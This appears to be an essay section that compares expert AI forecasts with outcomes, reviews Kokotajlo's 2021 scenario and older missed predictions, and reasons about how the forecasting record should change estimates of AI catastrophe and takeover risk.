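Experts have continued to underestimate AI. The table compares four of their forecasts with what happened, including one from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and one from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math questions, each with a million-dollar reward.

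| Who | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 | 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% | 2026 |
| Expert panel | AI solves a third of the hard problems on a programming benchmark | End of 2030 | Soon after the survey closed |
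| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

All four mainly involve mathematics or software, where AI has improved fastest. People who follow AI closely have also done better over shorter periods. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

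### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and earlier misses

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well, and he is right about the technology. Kokotajlo expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, chatbots to become popular, and assistants that could act for their users to arrive in 2026. He underestimated how quickly AI would improve at the strategy game Diplomacy. He expected it to reach expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

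Kokotajlo's political predictions have been less accurate. He expected AI propaganda to become powerful enough to divide the public into groups with separate views of reality, but researchers have found little sign that AI persuasion works on a large scale outside experiments. People also remember a scenario that came true more easily than the many that didn't, so one success is weaker evidence than it would be if we had picked him out in advance.

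Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than has occurred. He and his colleagues have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In April 2026, Eli Lifland moved his median for fully automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited faster growth in time horizons, but Kokotajlo's own estimate changed partly because he relaxed his criterion. He had thought that an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before a company would choose it over its engineers. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. Such a revision is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

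Some earlier forecast dates have passed. Vernor Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky was an accelerationist then and later became a risk advocate, so the miss counts as much against his earlier position as his later one. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans.

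### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who expected fast progress have earned some trust in their forecasts of what AI will be able to do next. How far that trust should extend to forecasts of catastrophe depends on how closely the risk of catastrophe is tied to AI's capabilities. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked the expert panel in May and June to estimate the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work.

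Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance should put the risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If the forecasting record persuades that person to raise the 30% to 80%, the risk becomes 8.4%. That is nearly double, but far below the figures of MIRI's leaders. (The panel itself hasn't said how likely rapid progress is. An early report appeared to give it 23%, but *Introducing LEAP* records a correction: the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose that description of AI in 2030.)

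An intelligence explosion is harder to judge from past forecasts, because people did most of the research while those forecasts came true. Correctly predicting that a trend would continue is little evidence that it will steepen. METR's findings at Anthropic are a better test, and they favour the people who expected AI to speed up its own development.

The record contains even less evidence about how powerful AI could become. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Such an event would show that AI can be dangerous, but not that it could overpower everyone.

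Forecasts of AI catastrophe may never get a fair test. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median expert put it at 3%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about who is right. If one person puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% a year and another puts it at 1%, a year without a takeover multiplies the odds that the first is right rather than the second by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. It would take about seven such years to halve those odds.
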